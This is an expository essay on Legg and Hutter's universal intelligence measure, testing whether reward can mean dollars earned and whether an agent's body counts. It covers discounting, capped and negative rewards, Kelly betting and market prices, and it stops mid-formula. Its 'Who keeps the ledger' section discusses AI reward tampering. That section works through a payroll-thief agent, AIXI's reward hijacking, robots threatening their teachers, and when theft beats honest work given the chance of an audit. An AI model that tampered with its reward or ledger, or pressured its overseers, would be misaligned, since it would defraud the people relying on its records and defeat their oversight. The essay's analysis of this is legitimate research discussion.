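# Universal intelligence measures: reading reward as dollars earned, and whether an agent's body should count

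## Universal intelligence and the two questions about it

Universal intelligence is a numerical measure of machine intelligence developed by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It scores a system by the reward the system can expect to collect across every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments count for more. The system may be a chess program, a robot or a person at a keyboard. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) introduced the idea in two pages, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gave the full argument.

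Legg and Hutter started with a plain statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They distilled it from existing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, about seventy according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and then replaced each phrase with mathematics. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) base their account of superintelligence on this measure in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, though they add that they do not mean the score literally.

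### Agent, environment and reward

An agent and its environment take turns sending each other signals. The agent, which is the thing being scored, sends an action. The environment, which is everything the agent interacts with, sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

Legg and Hutter convey the goal through a numerical reward rather than an instruction, because to follow an instruction the agent would have to understand language. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog in words, but can hand out treats at the right moments, and the dog will work out what earns them. AI researchers call this arrangement reinforcement learning. The goal is contained in the environment, in the rule that determines when reward arrives, so whoever specifies an environment also specifies a task.

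Formally, the agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given all actions, observations and rewards so far. The environment μ is a rule of the same kind for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so a neural network and a very large lookup table both qualify.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $0 or $1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half its rounds on average, and an agent that always guesses zero, or always two, wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, the best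 guess can change. For example, two heads becomes the better bet once each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, and a learning agent would notice this from the tosses and switch.

### Adding up the reward

The next step is to turn a stream of rewards into one number, which is harder than it looks. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), compares two agents. A settled agent finds a reward of 0.5 at once and takes it every round. An exploring agent averages 0.1 for 90 rounds, then discovers how to get 1 and gets it every round after that. The settled agent leads 50 to 19 after 100 rounds but trails 500 to 919 after 1,000.

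Which agent did better depends on how much later rewards count. Under discounting, the standard method, a reward counts for a fixed fraction of what the same reward would have counted for one round earlier. In Legg's example, the exploring agent does better only if that fraction exceeds about 0.991. An agent's evaluation then depends on a number somebody has to choose, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure that didn't require this choice.

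Their solution is to admit only environments in which the total reward, over the whole endless run of play, can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then just the expected sum of its rewards:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The Two Coins Game as first described breaks this rule, since two correct guesses already earn $2. Multiplying the reward in round k by 2^(−k), a scaling that Legg and Hutter use in other toy environments, fixes this. A correct guess now earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third, and a player who never missed would earn exactly 1 in total. Always guessing one head has a value of 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/2. Always guessing zero and always guessing two each have a value of 1/4.

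The scaling gives the early rounds most of the weight. Half the total reward now depends on the first toss, and an agent that needs ten rounds to detect a bias has less than a thousandth of the total left to earn. Legg answers that the measure covers every environment that respects the cap, including versions of the same game whose payments shrink far more slowly. The environments, rather than the scoring rule, therefore determine how heavily early rewards count, and they include every degree of impatience.

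### Weighting the environments

In the mathematical definition, "a wide range of environments" means all computable environments that stay within the cap. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of what comes next. What comes next can still be unpredictable. For example, a very short program can calculate the odds of a fair coin toss, though no program can predict the result.

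There are infinitely many such environments, so an average cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that IQ tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

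Universal intelligence measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin-toss results almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string will print it. For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes its rule. Each environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in that program's length halves the weight.

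Putting the pieces together gives universal intelligence, written with the Greek capital upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Here E is the set of computable environments with capped reward. The weights sum to at most 1 and no value exceeds 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the scaled Two Coins Game takes 20 bits to describe. Its weight is then about one in a million. The game adds about half a millionth to the Υ of an agent that always guesses one head, and about a quarter of a millionth to the Υ of an agent that always guesses zero. A 10-bit environment has about a thousand times the game's weight.

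Program length depends on the computer that runs the programs, called the reference machine. Here it is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine lengthens the shortest program for an object by at most the length of a translator between the two machines. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit in K halves the weight, so a 30-bit translator could change the weight by a factor of about a billion. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, and that someone could even choose a machine to favour one environment. Genewein and colleagues also think the choice may matter in practice.

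For simple agents, the formula gives sensible rankings. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom in round k receives a reward of 2^(−k−4). An agent that climbs in round k receives nothing, then slides down in round k+1 for a reward of 2^(−(k+1)). Over the two rounds, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting. An agent that looks only one reward ahead stays at the bottom, while an agent that looks two ahead climbs. The agent with more foresight gets the higher Υ because many environments require some planning.

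The results are odder for specialists. Legg compares Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a trivial program that can learn to predict only endless zeros or endless ones. The trivial program scores higher because its two environments are so much simpler than chess. Legg admits that intuition would rank Deep Blue higher. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more generally that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

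Any set of weights over an infinite list must eventually shrink towards zero, so some favouritism is unavoidable. But favouring short programs is a choice, and a different purpose might justify a different choice.

### AIXI, and why Υ is a definition and not a test

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, scores highest on Υ by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment μ as possible, with weight 2^(−K(μ)). It revises these weights as observations arrive and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI and the measure must share a reference machine for this result to hold. AIXI must also use capped rewards instead of its usual discounting.

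Even then, AIXI does not do best in every environment, because it maximises the weighted sum over all of them. In the fair Two Coins Game, for example, the agent that always guesses one head is optimal from the first toss, while AIXI still has to learn the odds.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ for a real machine, because K cannot be computed. To be certain that a program is the shortest one for some object, one would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this, the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable. Even if K were known, there would be infinitely many environments to test.

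Legg and Hutter accept this, but they say they are offering a definition, which can be right even if no test fully captures it. They compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it contains no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can verify that, so in practice people run a battery of statistical checks. If passing those checks were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. It is therefore better to keep the ideal definition and improve the checks. The argument is good, and it applies to any practical score that people begin to treat as intelligence itself.

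A test based on Υ needs a finite sample of environments and a computable substitute for K. The usual candidate is Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a short program that runs for a very long time no longer counts as simple. The C-test of 1998 used Kt to grade the difficulty of letter series. For example, "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. Legg and Hutter objected that the test requires examinees only to predict, not to act.

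The newest version, by the C-test's co-inventor Hernández-Orallo (2026, *Artificiality's First Exam*), uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is now a prompt, and its length depends on how improbable its words are under the model, so ideas familiar in human culture have short programs. He gave the test to twelve language models, and their success fell as Kt rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. This is decent evidence that this kind of complexity tracks difficulty. But the items are still sequences to continue, so the objection about acting still applies.

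### The two questions

The definition of Υ doesn't specify what reward is. In the Two Coins Game it is a dollar, but points or dog treats would give the same values. Can reward be read as money earned, with the sum limited to practical environments, meaning the tasks that people face or pay for? This dollar reading is attractive because it would replace a sum that nobody can compute with an amount an accountant can check.

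Reading reward as dollars earned changes both what the reward means and which environments count in the formula. There are precedents for changing the environments without treating reward as money. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests adjusting the complexity measure to reflect knowledge of the world, and Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the tasks to those of present and future human interest.

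Earning money must also be distinguished from having it. In a forum exchange, *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, one commenter objects that a gift of a billion dollars would vastly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals without making them any smarter. The reply is that wealth is a fact about the state of one world, whereas the agent that Υ scores brings only its reasoning to each environment. This is correct for Υ, but less convincing for a test that counts money in the actual economy, where an agent's starting balance affects what it can do next.

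The other question is whether a better body makes an agent more intelligent or only better equipped. Υ scores a rule for choosing actions, but a robot also has arms, cameras, and a limit on what it can lift. Legg imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking cut off from his wheelchair and speech computer, able to achieve very little but no less intelligent. A comment in *Intelligence measures an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range* counts the body as part of the environment. That would settle the question, though anyone who thinks that seeing and grasping are part of intelligence will object.

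The two questions are linked because an agent's body can affect how much it earns. If two warehouse robots run the same control software and are paid per crate, the one with the better arm will earn more. The dollar reading gives that robot the higher score, so anyone who adopts this reading also has to decide whether the arm is part of the agent.

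## Turning dollars into a reward signal

Nobody seems to have proposed in print that reward be read as dollars earned. Legg and Hutter use "profit" as a loose synonym for success, and some of their examples have cash rewards, but they never say that reward means money. *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (Hutter, 2016) lists "making money on the stock market" among the tasks that reinforcement learning covers, along with playing soccer, flying a helicopter and passing a Turing test. The dollar reading would make money the unit of reward for all of these tasks, not just the aim of one.

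The framework allows reward to mean dollars earned because it doesn't specify what the reward number stands for. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls the choice of reward space a "free variable" of the theory, and shows that a Bayesian agent whose only rewards are 0 and 1 can learn just as well as one with a richer set. Dollar amounts are therefore acceptable in themselves, but earnings don't obey the rules that Υ imposes on rewards. Each way of making them fit involves a choice, and some of these choices change which agent scores higher.

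### Capping and discounting

Each reward must lie between 0 and 1, and the total over an endless run can't exceed 1, but earnings have no such limit. A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, objects that a bounded total does not reflect reality. A commenter correctly replies that without a bound you might end up comparing infinities. An agent that earns $1 a day forever and an agent that earns $1,000 a day forever both have an infinite total, so their totals can't be used to rank them.

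Suppose, then, that no single payment counts for more than D dollars, and write d_k for the dollars earned in round k. The reward is:

r_k = 2^(−k) d_k / D

Dividing each payment d_k by D puts it between 0 and 1. The factor 2^(−k), which Legg and Hutter use in their playground slide example, keeps the total at or below 1. Any currency works as long as d_k and D are in the same one. With D = $1,000, an agent that earns $500 in every round has a value of 1/2.

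So does an agent that earns $1,000 in the first round and never works again. The halving heavily favors early earnings. $1,000 in round 11 counts for about as much as 98 cents in round 1. If a round is a month, the halving amounts to an interest rate of 100% a month.

Gentler schedules are available. Ordinary discounting, with γ as its fixed fraction, gives:

r_k = (1 − γ) γ^(k−1) d_k / D

Halving is the case γ = 1/2. Legg and Hutter estimate that an agent with discount factor γ plans about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. They also consider dividing the reward in round k by k², which makes an agent plan further ahead as it ages. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* allows any sequence of weights, including one that counts a fixed number of rounds equally and ignores the rest, as a company does when it reports its profit for a year. Each sequence needs its own scaling constant to keep the weighted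 total within 1.

| How payments count | Round 11 relative to round 1 | How far ahead the agent plans |
|---|---|---|
| Halve each round | 0.1% | About 2 rounds |
| Multiply by 0.95 each round | 60% | About 20 rounds |
| Divide by k² | 0.8% | Further as the agent ages |
| Count 100 rounds equally, then stop | 100% | To round 100 |

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount factor, γ, by including environments with every possible payment schedule. A test made of actual jobs can't do that, so the tester has to pick one. Because the rewards are dollars, the tester could base it on the market interest rate. At 5% a year with monthly rounds, γ is about 0.996 and the agent plans about 20 years ahead.

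The cap D is harder to set. If D is $1,000, an agent gets no more credit for a million-dollar contract than for a thousand-dollar one. If D is $1 billion, a first payment of $100 adds one twenty-millionth to an agent's value under the halving rule. Tiny scores are harmless if only the ranking matters, since dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. This seems to favour a very high cap, but such a cap also gives full credit for rare jackpots, which matters once agents can gamble.

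### Losses and the slot machine

An agent that spends $1,200 on supplies and sells the result for $1,000 has earned −$200. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't allow negative rewards, but *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) lets rewards range from −1 to 1.

If rewards can be negative, their total may not exist. For example, if an environment gives rewards of 1 and −1 in turn forever, the running total never settles. Alexander and Hutter therefore allow only "well-behaved" environments, meaning computable ones in which every agent has a definite expected total between −1 and 1. The halving formula meets this condition whenever each d_k lies between −D and D. An agent that alternates between gaining and losing the full D gets 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − … = 1/3.

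An agent's Υ can now be negative, and Alexander and Hutter think it should be if the agent is good at collecting punishments. They define a dual for every agent, which behaves as the agent would if it mistook punishments for rewards. With a suitable reference machine, the dual's Υ is the negative of the original agent's, and an agent that ignores rewards has a Υ of zero.

I doubt that the zero score for indifference to money carries over to practical environments, though it would be a convenient baseline. The proof pairs every environment with an equally weighted one in which gains and losses are swapped, and the economy has few such pairs. For example, many employers pay people to clean floors, but hardly any charge people the same amount to do it.

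A tester might avoid negative numbers by adding the same amount to every payoff. This is harmless if an agent knows its environment and can't leave, because every strategy gains equally. Alexander and Hutter point out that this doesn't hold when the agent can quit. A player should never quit a slot machine that always pays between $0 and $1. Subtracting a dollar from every payoff leaves the odds unchanged, but the machine now pays between −$1 and $0. A sensible player leaves at once, because quitting still pays $0, which is now the best possible result.

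Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's death as the point when its environment stops sending observations and rewards. They show that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action leads to a positive reward. If all rewards are negative, it will seek death.

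For a business, the counterpart of death is closing down. If a market stall loses an average of 20 cents a round whatever its owner does, the owner should close it. But if the tester adds $1 to every payoff, the stall appears to make 80 cents a round, and the highest-scoring agent keeps it open forever. Losses should therefore count as negative numbers in the score, and breaking even as zero.

### One exchange rate or many

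Multiplying every reward in every environment by the same number leaves the ranking of agents unchanged, but using a different number for each environment can reverse it.

Suppose two tasks are equally complex, so they have the same weight w in Υ. One pays $10 on completion and the other pays $1,000. Agent A can do only the $10 task and agent B only the $1,000 task. For simplicity, each task pays once and without delay.

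If the tester divides each payment by the most that its task can pay, the agents tie:

A: w × 10/10 = w  
B: w × 1,000/1,000 = w

If the tester divides both payments by the same D = $1,000, agent B scores 100 times higher:

A: w × 10/1,000 = 0.01w  
B: w × 1,000/1,000 = w

The first method discards the prices, leaving a success rate that the tester could have calculated without considering money. It also requires a maximum for every task, which is obvious for a data-entry job but not for a trading account or a new company.

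With a single exchange rate, the score still measures dollars, but a task's contribution now depends on its pay as well as its simplicity. Each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight. A million-dollar task pays 100,000 times as much as a ten-dollar one, or about 2^16.6 times, so the million-dollar task can be about 16.6 bits more complex and still contribute equally. Using a single rate therefore in effect reweights the environments, even if the factor 2^(−K) stays in the formula.

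*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains that Legg and Hutter's measure takes rewards from the environment so that it doesn't favour agents whose own utility functions happen to produce high values. Payment by a customer serves the same purpose, because agent A can't raise its score by deciding that its $10 job was worth $1,000. Dividing earnings by a different number for each task brings the problem back, because the tester then makes that decision for agent A. I think only a single rate for all tasks deserves to be called a dollar reading.

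### Expected money and the risk of ruin

The value V is an expected total, so a small chance of a huge payment can outweigh near-certain ruin. For example, suppose an agent starts with $25 and bets on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In each of ten rounds, it bets as much of its balance as it likes on heads, gaining the amount of the bet if it wins and losing that amount if it doesn't. It then receives its final balance as a single payment.

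Every dollar bet gains 20 cents on average. An agent that maximises expected money therefore bets everything, every time. After ten rounds its expected balance is 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2 times the starting stake, or $155. But it avoids ruin only if it wins all ten bets, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. An agent that bets 20% of its balance each time does worse on average and far better in a typical run:

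| After ten rounds, starting with $25 | Bet everything | Bet 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected balance | $155 | $37 |
| Median balance | $0 | $31 |
| Lowest possible balance | $0 | $2.68 |
| Highest possible balance | $25,600 | $155 |

This makes V hard to estimate by experiment. In 100 separate runs of the game, the agent that bets everything has a 55% chance of being ruined every time. The tester would then record an average of $0 for the agent with the highest expected earnings.

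Maximising an expected total can also favour caution. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 a round and another gives 2, but the second has an even chance each time of ending the run. With the halving weights, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, because the rewards lost when a run ends outweigh the higher reward per round. In the coin game, by contrast, survivors double their balance each time, which more than makes up for the 40% chance of losing it.

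A logarithmic reward would produce more caution. It counts each doubling of the balance equally, so going from $10 to $20 is worth as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. An agent that bets a fraction f of its balance then maximises:

0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

The best fraction satisfies 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. This is called the Kelly stake. For a bet that either doubles or loses the stake, it equals 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning.

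Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, ran this game with real money. They gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance and young professionals at finance firms, and let them bet on a simulated 60% coin for half an hour, which was enough time for about 300 flips. They capped the payout at $250. Without the cap, betting the Kelly stake for 300 flips would give an expected balance of about $3.2 million but a median of only $10,504. In the experiment, 28% of the players went bust, and 18 of the 61 bet their whole balance on a single flip.

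Some of that boldness may have been sensible. Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, shows that a player with logarithmic utility and money outside the game can rationally bet more than the Kelly fraction of the money inside it. For a single flip, a player with $25 in the game and $100 elsewhere should bet 20% of $125, which is the whole $25. A tester who uses a logarithmic reward must therefore specify the agent's wealth, which Υ otherwise leaves out.

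The logarithm also breaks the bounds on reward, since it is minus infinity at a zero balance and has no upper limit as the balance grows. One fix is to set the reward to log(1 + b)/log(1 + D) for a final balance of b dollars, which stays between 0 and 1 as long as b does not exceed D. The added 1 acts like a dollar held outside the game.

Even without logarithms, the cap that Υ requires can make an agent more careful. In Haghani and Dewey's game, a player who bets everything each time reaches the $250 cap only by winning four flips in a row. This has a 13% chance, so the expected payout is about $32. In their simulations, betting a constant 10%, 15% or 20% of the balance reached the cap about 95% of the time, for an expected payout of just under $240. In the ten-round game, betting everything is still best if D is $25,600 or more, because the cap then doesn't reduce any possible winnings.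 The choice of D therefore affects how much the measure rewards risk-taking.

Either kind of reward can go into Υ, because the environment sets the payment rule. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over the whole history of interaction, which would let a tester score the final balance directly. But a logarithmic score is no longer a count of dollars, and literally counting dollars favours the agent that bets everything.

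### Who keeps the ledger

All of this assumes an accurate record of what the agent earned. Legg and Hutter discuss who issues the reward when they answer the objection that nothing makes the universe keep rewards within their cap. They reply that rewards for particular agents are not part of the universe itself, and that reward is an interpretation of the environment's state. In people, the body does the interpreting, for example by producing pain when they touch something hot. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. They suggest that taking drugs may be the human equivalent.

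Legg and Hutter describe a more accurate framework, in which a goal system separate from both agent and environment interprets the environment's state, issues the reward and enforces the cap. They fold this system into the environment to keep the definition simple. Under the dollar reading, the goal system would be whoever reads the ledger, subtracts the losses and applies D.

A reward measured in dollars is still open to tampering, even though banks and customers keep the records, because a bank balance is an entry in a database. Suppose D is $1,000 and an honest agent earns $500 a month as a bookkeeper, for a value of 1/2. Another agent finds the payroll password and credits itself with $1,000 every month. If nobody notices, its value is 1, the highest possible. The formula adds up reward regardless of how the agent got it, so in this environment the thief is the better agent by definition.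 Finding the password may well have taken intelligence, but the thief has not earned the money in any ordinary sense.

Researchers disagree about whether a very capable agent would tamper with its own reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* says that AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" prevents people from using it for arbitrary tasks. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a forum post, explains that such an agent optimises only the input it receives, so given the chance it would tamper with that input instead of improving the world. Hutter expects AIXI to refuse drugs because they lead to death and so to little reward in the long run, but he notes that this is contested. He also says that any super-intelligent robot could manipulate or threaten its teacher into giving more reward.

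Hutter's argument about drugs works only if tampering makes the agent lose future reward. For the payroll thief, that depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an audit each month, before payday, catches the thief with probability q, and a thief who is caught never earns again. With the halving weights, theft is worth (1 − q)/(1 + q), which is more than honest work if q is below 1/3. With γ = 0.996, based on a 5% interest rate, honest work is worth more once q exceeds about 0.4%. A patient agent has much more to lose, so the choice of discounting also affects how much auditing a test needs.

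Changing the utility function alone would not remove the problem. Wyeth and Hutter want users to be able to specify what the agent pursues, partly because AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators chose. But their utility function still applies to a history of actions and observations, and an agent that can falsify a bank statement can also falsify what it observes. A commenter on *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* similarly argues that preferences are about states of the world, which the agent can't fully see.

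The separate goal system therefore helps only to the extent that the agent can't reach it. A tester could keep the official ledger on a machine the agent can't access, and credit a payment only after the customer confirms the work. The agent might still deceive the customer, and the tester might not find out for months. Taking the money back would then require a negative reward, which Legg and Hutter's original definition doesn't allow.

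## What a score in dollars rewards and what it misses

An accurate ledger shows which agent earned more, but not necessarily which is more intelligent. The argument for treating earnings as a measure of intelligence is that money puts unlike tasks on one scale, the test designer doesn't set the prices, and people pay for what is useful to them.

### The case for money

Any test with many tasks needs a rule for how much each one counts. The Turing Ratio is a proposal to rate AI systems on many games and tasks, much as chess federations rate players. Legg and Hutter object that nobody had worked out which tasks to include or how important each was. Prices offer a ready way to set each task's importance, which is to count it in proportion to its pay.

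In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wanted to compare minds with different preferences, which is hard because utility has no natural unit. A mind makes the same choices if all its utilities are multiplied by five. Market prices would supply a unit, but he objects that using them only leaves the valuing to somebody else, and "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". This objection is strong for shares in a new company, whose price is a guess about the future, but weak for a boiler repair, because the buyer knows by evening whether the house is warm.

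Taking prices from the market also stops a designer from choosing weights to favour a particular system. But market prices depend on what everyone else can do. Suppose a translation program earns $400 per contract while its only competitors are people. Its developer then sells copies, and competition drives the price down to $4. The program hasn't changed, but its score per contract has fallen by 99%. Legg and Hutter reject IQ for machines partly because it ranks a person relative to a population, and a dollar score has the same defect. A tester could freeze prices at some date, but the scores would then depend on which date the tester chose.

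A customer who pays $50 for a repair presumably values it at more than $50, so the seller's income measures only part of the repair's usefulness. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that this part can be tiny. The rest of society usually gets most of the value of an innovation, and the typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing or even lose a little. An agent that discovers a cheaper fertiliser and publishes the recipe would score below one that sells a few bags of the old kind.

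### Rich buyers, free work and fraud

Prices also depend on how much the buyer can pay. If two agents diagnose the same illness equally well, one for a patient who can pay $2,000 and the other for a patient who can pay $20, their scores differ a hundredfold. Giving both agents the same patients fixes this comparison but not comparisons between tasks, where an agent that smooths rich people's wrinkles can still outscore one that cures poor people's malaria. The tester could give more weight to a poor buyer's dollar, but then the tester would be setting prices again.

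A score in dollars gives no credit for unpaid work, such as teaching one's child to read or maintaining free software as a volunteer. A natural fix is to credit such work with what it would cost to hire someone to do it. This is reasonable for cooking or childcare, which have a going wage, but much harder for a mathematical proof that its discoverer gives away.

A score in dollars counts the proceeds of fraud in full, even when nobody tampers with the ledger. If an agent sells worthless shares for $10,000, the ledger correctly shows $10,000. A trader who gains $500 because another trader loses $500 also gets full credit, though the two have together produced nothing.

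If a tester subtracted the losses that an agent causes others, the best poker player in the world would score zero, even though outwitting an opponent takes intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, intelligence depends on whether an agent achieves goals, not on whether the goals are good. A tester who wants to measure intelligence should therefore count the trader's $500, which means giving up the argument that dollars track usefulness to others. The $500 should come out if the tester cares about usefulness instead, but then the score no longer measures intelligence.

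### Agents that want something else

Most people want money for what it buys, and many stop trying to earn more once they have enough. Gamez argues in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* that intelligent people often choose hard goals, such as scientific breakthroughs, and so may collect less reward than people who are content with beer and Netflix. Chen (2026) adds in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a reward can't be used to compare agents fairly if some want it more than others. In a puzzle game, an AI system may aim only for the score while a person gives up some points to have more fun. Paying both $5 a level wouldn't make the comparison much fairer if the person doesn't care about $5.

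A low score could mean that an agent can't earn money or that it doesn't want to. Legg and Hutter partly address this problem. They argue that an agent that pursued no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence, so a test has to fix some goal. Chen considers assuming that every subject pursues the reward. This makes the comparison fair but ignores some of what people mean by intelligence, such as the ability to delay gratification. The assumption is easier to defend for a program whose developer has trained it to earn than for a person.

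A very negative score may be more informative. If an agent's stock picks reliably do worse than the market, anyone who bets against them will profit, fees aside, so the agent must be detecting a real pattern. Alexander and Hutter discuss taking the absolute value of Υ for this reason. They regard the signed score as a measure of performance, and the absolute value as an equally valid measure of the ability to push rewards to either extreme. But the absolute value works badly when the reward is money, because anyone can reliably lose money by giving it away.

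### Bacteria and banknotes

Legg and Hutter face a similar difficulty in testing animals. A child's IQ score predicts school results, which gives some assurance that the test measures something, but animals have no obvious equivalent of school results. They remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. With enough food, a bacterium that divides every half hour would have 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, descendants after a day. Offspring, like dollars, are easy to count and hard to dispute, but bacteria produce them without any thought. Earning money doesn't require thought either, since a toll bridge can bring in income all day without making any decisions.

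The best reply is that a toll bridge earns money in only one environment, while a high Υ requires success in a wide range of them. Chen doubts that succeeding in many environments is enough to show intelligence, since some viruses infect many species and tardigrades survive both freezing and high pressure, yet few people call either intelligent. Still, $10,000 earned from a hundred different kinds of jobs is much better evidence of intelligence than $10,000 in tolls.

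Even when an agent does make decisions, its earnings can be a poor guide to how good those decisions were. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The questioner hands over the note if the player answers "Yes" and keeps it if the answer is "No". After a few rounds, any sensible player says "Yes" every time, but a player who says "Yes" in round 13 gets shot. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say "No" in that round and survive by luck.

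Suppose both players have collected all twelve notes so far. The sensible player dies with $120. The other, whose attention lapses in round 13, goes on to collect the last seven notes and leaves with $190. The lapse was still the worse choice, given what either of them knew. (The ledger takes an odd view of the shooting, which appears only as lost notes. A player who answers at random can expect about $78, and so does worse in dollars than the one who dies.)

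Υ handles this game by giving simpler games more weight. In the simpler version, without the gun, a "Yes" in round 13 gains $10. With the gun, it costs $70. If the gun adds 10 bits to the description, the version with the gun has about a thousandth of the weight of the other, so "Yes" is easily the better answer overall. Repeating the game with the gun would not show this, because the questioner shoots every time. A test in dollars therefore needs many different jobs as well as many runs of each.

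### Letting the goal vary

Legg and Hutter themselves leave the reward arbitrary, and Genewein and colleagues note that it can be any computable function. This favours agents that quickly learn what is rewarded, since knowing how to run a shop doesn't help in an environment that rewards turning left.

The score mixes solving a task with learning what the task is, a drawback that Legg and Hutter take from research on animals. If reward is read as dollars earned, an agent can know from the start that it should earn money. This partly separates the two, but it favours agents that already know about human commerce, such as a language model trained on the web.

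Another option is to score each agent by its own goals, using a utility function over histories instead of reward. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), this function gives every history a number between 0 and 1. Wyeth and Hutter's version also covers agents that seek surprise for its own sake, so a scholar who wants only to learn could score as well as a merchant.

If agents are scored by their own utility functions, an agent whose utility is 1 whatever happens could score highly. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a forum post, calls this the degeneracy problem, in which very simple agents are optimal for some utility functions. Rewards from the environment prevent this kind of favouritism. Gamez imagines an environment that switches at random between 0 and 1, and an agent that adopts every possible pattern of the next 1,000 steps as a goal. One of the patterns is bound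 to occur, so the agent achieves a goal without doing anything to bring it about.

*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests averaging over utility functions, with more weight on simpler ones, when the agent's own is unknown. Goals that every history satisfies then give all agents the same credit and can't affect the ranking. But the average no longer scores an agent by its own utility function, and the resulting measure is close to Υ again.

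Money without a cap would also make a poor utility function. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proves that if an agent treats every computable environment as possible and its utility has no bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof relies on assumptions, one of which he admits may be implausible.

### Predicting instead of earning

Gamez drops reward and scores an agent by how accurately it predicts, partly because he thinks a score based on reward mixes up understanding a problem with having the strength to carry out the solution. He also argues that a variable named "reward" in a computer program is just a number that people have labelled.

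Different agents perceive different things. A dog can smell what a person can't, and a small robot may detect only distances. Gamez therefore asks each agent to predict its own internal states, such as its next sensor readings, by giving a probability to each possible value. He compares the predicted probabilities pᵢ with the actual ones qᵢ using the Hellinger distance:

H = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The Hellinger distance H between the predicted and actual probabilities is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, and each prediction scores 1 − H. Suppose a sensor is certain to read "wall". An agent that gives "wall" a 90% chance and "empty" 10% scores 0.77. An agent that gives each 50% scores 0.46, which is high for a pure guess. Gamez acknowledges that guessing scores above zero and suggests subtracting that amount.

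The agent's score in one environment is:

(K/L) × Σ (1 − H)

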